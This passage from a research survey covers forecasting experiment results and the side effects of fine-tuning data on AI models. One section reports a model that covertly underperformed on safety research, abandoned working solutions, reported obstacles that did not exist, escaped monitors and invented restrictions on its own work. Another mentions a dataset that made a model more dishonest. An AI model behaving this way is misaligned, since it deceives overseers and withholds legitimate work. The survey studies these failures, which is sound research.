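| Best expert on each topic, chosen afterwards | 45 | 60.0% |
| Fine-tuned system | 45 | 64.4% |
| Fine-tuned system | 1,585 | 77% |

The system's score on the 45 pairs has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so it is barely distinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing. The result on all 1,585 pairs is much more certain.

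The experts hardly agreed with one another either. On average, an expert's answer matched the majority 75.1% of the time. Five people tossing coins would match their majority about 69% of the time, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority.

Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored 51.9% even with the search tool. This score may understate the model's skill, because Wen and colleagues asked each question twice, with the methods in opposite orders, and marked an answer wrong if it changed. A model that gave the same answer both times on 80% of questions, and was right on 65% of those, would score only 52%.

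Published papers usually introduce a method that beats older ones, so a system could score well just by picking the newer method. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy depended little on which method was newer. Their system also scored 63.6% on unpublished ideas. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) extends the approach to smaller models with eight billion weights, using results from public leaderboards.

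No forecaster can be expected to be right every time when two methods perform similarly, because the random seed may decide which one wins. Suppose one method is better on average by one standard deviation of the difference between two runs, one from each method. It will win about 84% of single comparisons, and a forecaster who always picks it will be wrong in the other 16%.

### Forecasts from the training data

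Developers choosing between two methods usually want to know which performs better on average, but they also want to know whether a new dataset will have side effects. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people and language models can predict these effects, using 64 fine-tuning datasets that varied in how surprising their effects were. In 63% of trials, machine learning researchers who looked at the data correctly identified a behaviour it caused, compared with 50% for guessing. A frontier language model reached 86%, although larger models were not reliably better than smaller ones.

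These datasets came from a search for data that looks ordinary but has effects that readers don't expect, so the researchers' 63% does not show how well people would do on typical data. Such cases do occur in practice, however. Ye and colleagues mention a dataset for teaching business skills that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7. No one found out that the data had made the model more dishonest until after its release. Anthropic used that finding to improve the training of the next version.

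Frontier models did much worse on a different forecasting task. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee et al., 2026) posed more than 5,000 questions about 17 models, 32 fine-tuning datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and flattery. Each question asked whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would significantly increase one kind of failure, by more than the model usually drifts when trained on harmless data.

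One measure used to score the forecasts was AUROC, the probability that a forecaster gives a higher estimate to a random case in which the failure increased than to a random case in which it did not. Guessing gives 0.5. Frontier models that read only 100 training examples and the question scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Models that forecast the effects of fine-tuning on themselves did worse than chance, so models seem to have no special ability to predict how training will change them.

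The two studies are compatible because a reader may recognize that a dataset encourages flattery without knowing whether the effect will be strong enough to show up in a particular model. Ye and colleagues mainly tested whether readers could recognize what a dataset encourages, while Chen and colleagues tested whether they could predict if the effect would appear in a particular model.

Chen and colleagues then built a better forecaster from four numbers:

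- how often this kind of failure had increased in earlier fine-tuning experiments;
- how consistently the dataset pushes a model towards this failure, as judged by a language model that reads the data;
- how strongly the dataset pushes towards whichever failure it encourages most;
- how often the model already shows the failure before fine-tuning.

A simple statistical formula, fitted to results from weaker models and other datasets, turned these numbers into a probability. Its AUROC on five stronger models was 0.801. Its average squared error was 0.134, compared with about 0.172 for always forecasting 22%, the share of test cases in which the failure increased.

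The formula relied almost entirely on the third number, which is not specific to the failure in question, so it mostly predicted whether a dataset would make models worse in general. Such a prediction is the kind of coarse-graining that Stein and Raidl recommend, and it resembles Søgaard's idea of predicting a model's properties from a few characteristics of its data. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) also works at a coarse level, studying how fine-tuning affects a model's broad values instead of tracing the effects of single examples.

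The forecasts cannot yet replace testing the trained model. Chen and colleagues measured failures with multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect how a model behaves in open conversation. When they used their signals to remove suspicious examples from a real dataset, the resulting models usually did better on those questions but showed little improvement on a test of open-ended behaviour. The study covered only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy given answers, and not reinforcement learning.

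Other methods use a model's internal signals instead of asking a language model to judge the text. One uses persona vectors, which are directions in those signals that correspond to traits such as flattery. A developer can find the flattery direction by comparing the average signals for flattering and neutral answers. Suppose the answers in a new dataset average 2.0 along this direction, while the model's own answers to the same questions average 0.5. The difference of 1.5 suggests fine-tuning on the dataset will make the model more flattering.

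*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that persona vectors form early in pre-training, and that those taken from early checkpoints can still steer the finished model. This makes them more plausible as a forecasting tool, because a vector that kept changing would be a poor guide to the effects of further training. But a vector that can steer a model may not predict the results of training it.

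A forecast can also get the direction of an effect right and its size wrong. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) describes a method that predicted a hidden preference would appear in 23.2% of a model's answers after fine-tuning, but it appeared in 63.4%. Screening the data for keywords or related meanings predicted no effect, so even this rough forecast would have been a useful warning. In the four comparisons with reported times, the method took between about 10% and 27% of the computing time of fine-tuning, which leaves time to change the data before training.

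### An effect that developers found afterwards

Persona vectors and the questions of Chen and colleagues require someone to name a behaviour in advance. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model was doing worse work on safety research without saying so, and that OpenAI's monitors had mostly missed this. According to OpenAI, as quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, staff first noticed the model abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself.

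OpenAI then built pairs of programming tasks that differed only in names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no difference, so experience with that model would not have led people to expect the gap.

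*OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes the search for a cause. The gap grew from almost zero to six percentage points during reinforcement learning. OpenAI found one automatic grader that, in certain tests, rated hidden underperformance above both open refusal and a complete solution. It also found a fine-tuning dataset that made models more likely to invent restrictions on what they were allowed to do. OpenAI could not show that either was the cause.

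In one experiment, OpenAI took the change that training on this dataset had made to Astra's weights and subtracted it from the final weights. The gap disappeared, and the model completed more of the safety tasks. The subtraction may have removed tendencies that came from elsewhere as well as the dataset's contribution, because in a nonlinear model, unlike a linear one, the effect of a change to the weights can depend on the other weights. OpenAI did not treat the experiment as proof.

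When OpenAI excluded every attempt in which the model's written reasoning contained even a brief ethical concern, the gap shrank to 0.75 points. IT之家 reports that OpenAI considers excessive caution the simplest explanation, and that telling the model to be careful made the performance drop 50% larger. These findings help explain when the model underperforms, but not which part of training caused this.

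OpenAI had far better access to Astra's training than any outside researcher, but still could not say how the behaviour arose. This is close to what Søgaard means by training-opacity, and it supports Stein and Raidl's point that full access does not guarantee understanding. Repeating the relevant training without the suspected grader or dataset, using several seeds for each version, would be a more direct test, but it would be very expensive for a model of this size.

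### Choosing experiments

When forecasts are unreliable, researchers have to rely on experiments, so they need to choose them well. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well people and models do this on eight open-ended machine learning tasks, such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. The person or model being tested designed experiments for a fixed coding agent to run, then interpreted the results. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100 GPU.

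At least two of 24 recruited experts attempted each task. Claude Opus 5.5 used computation 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), which means roughly that it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. Among frontier models, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration.

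These results do not show that Opus 5.5 can predict what an experiment will find, because Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark also rewards learning quickly from a wrong guess. It measures the results that researchers reach and the computation they use. Suppose a researcher has to find the best of eight learning rates. If she guesses wrongly, tests three, notices a trend and then finds the best value, she ends with the same model as someone who guessed correctly and tested only that value, and she has used only a little more computation.

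Anthropic's TASTE benchmark measures how well models agree with experts. Models compare 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and the correct answers are the preferences of experienced researchers. Anthropic estimates that other researchers would agree with those preferences 77% of the time. A model could match every preference and still be wrong about which experiment would work, as the experts in the study by Wen and colleagues often were.
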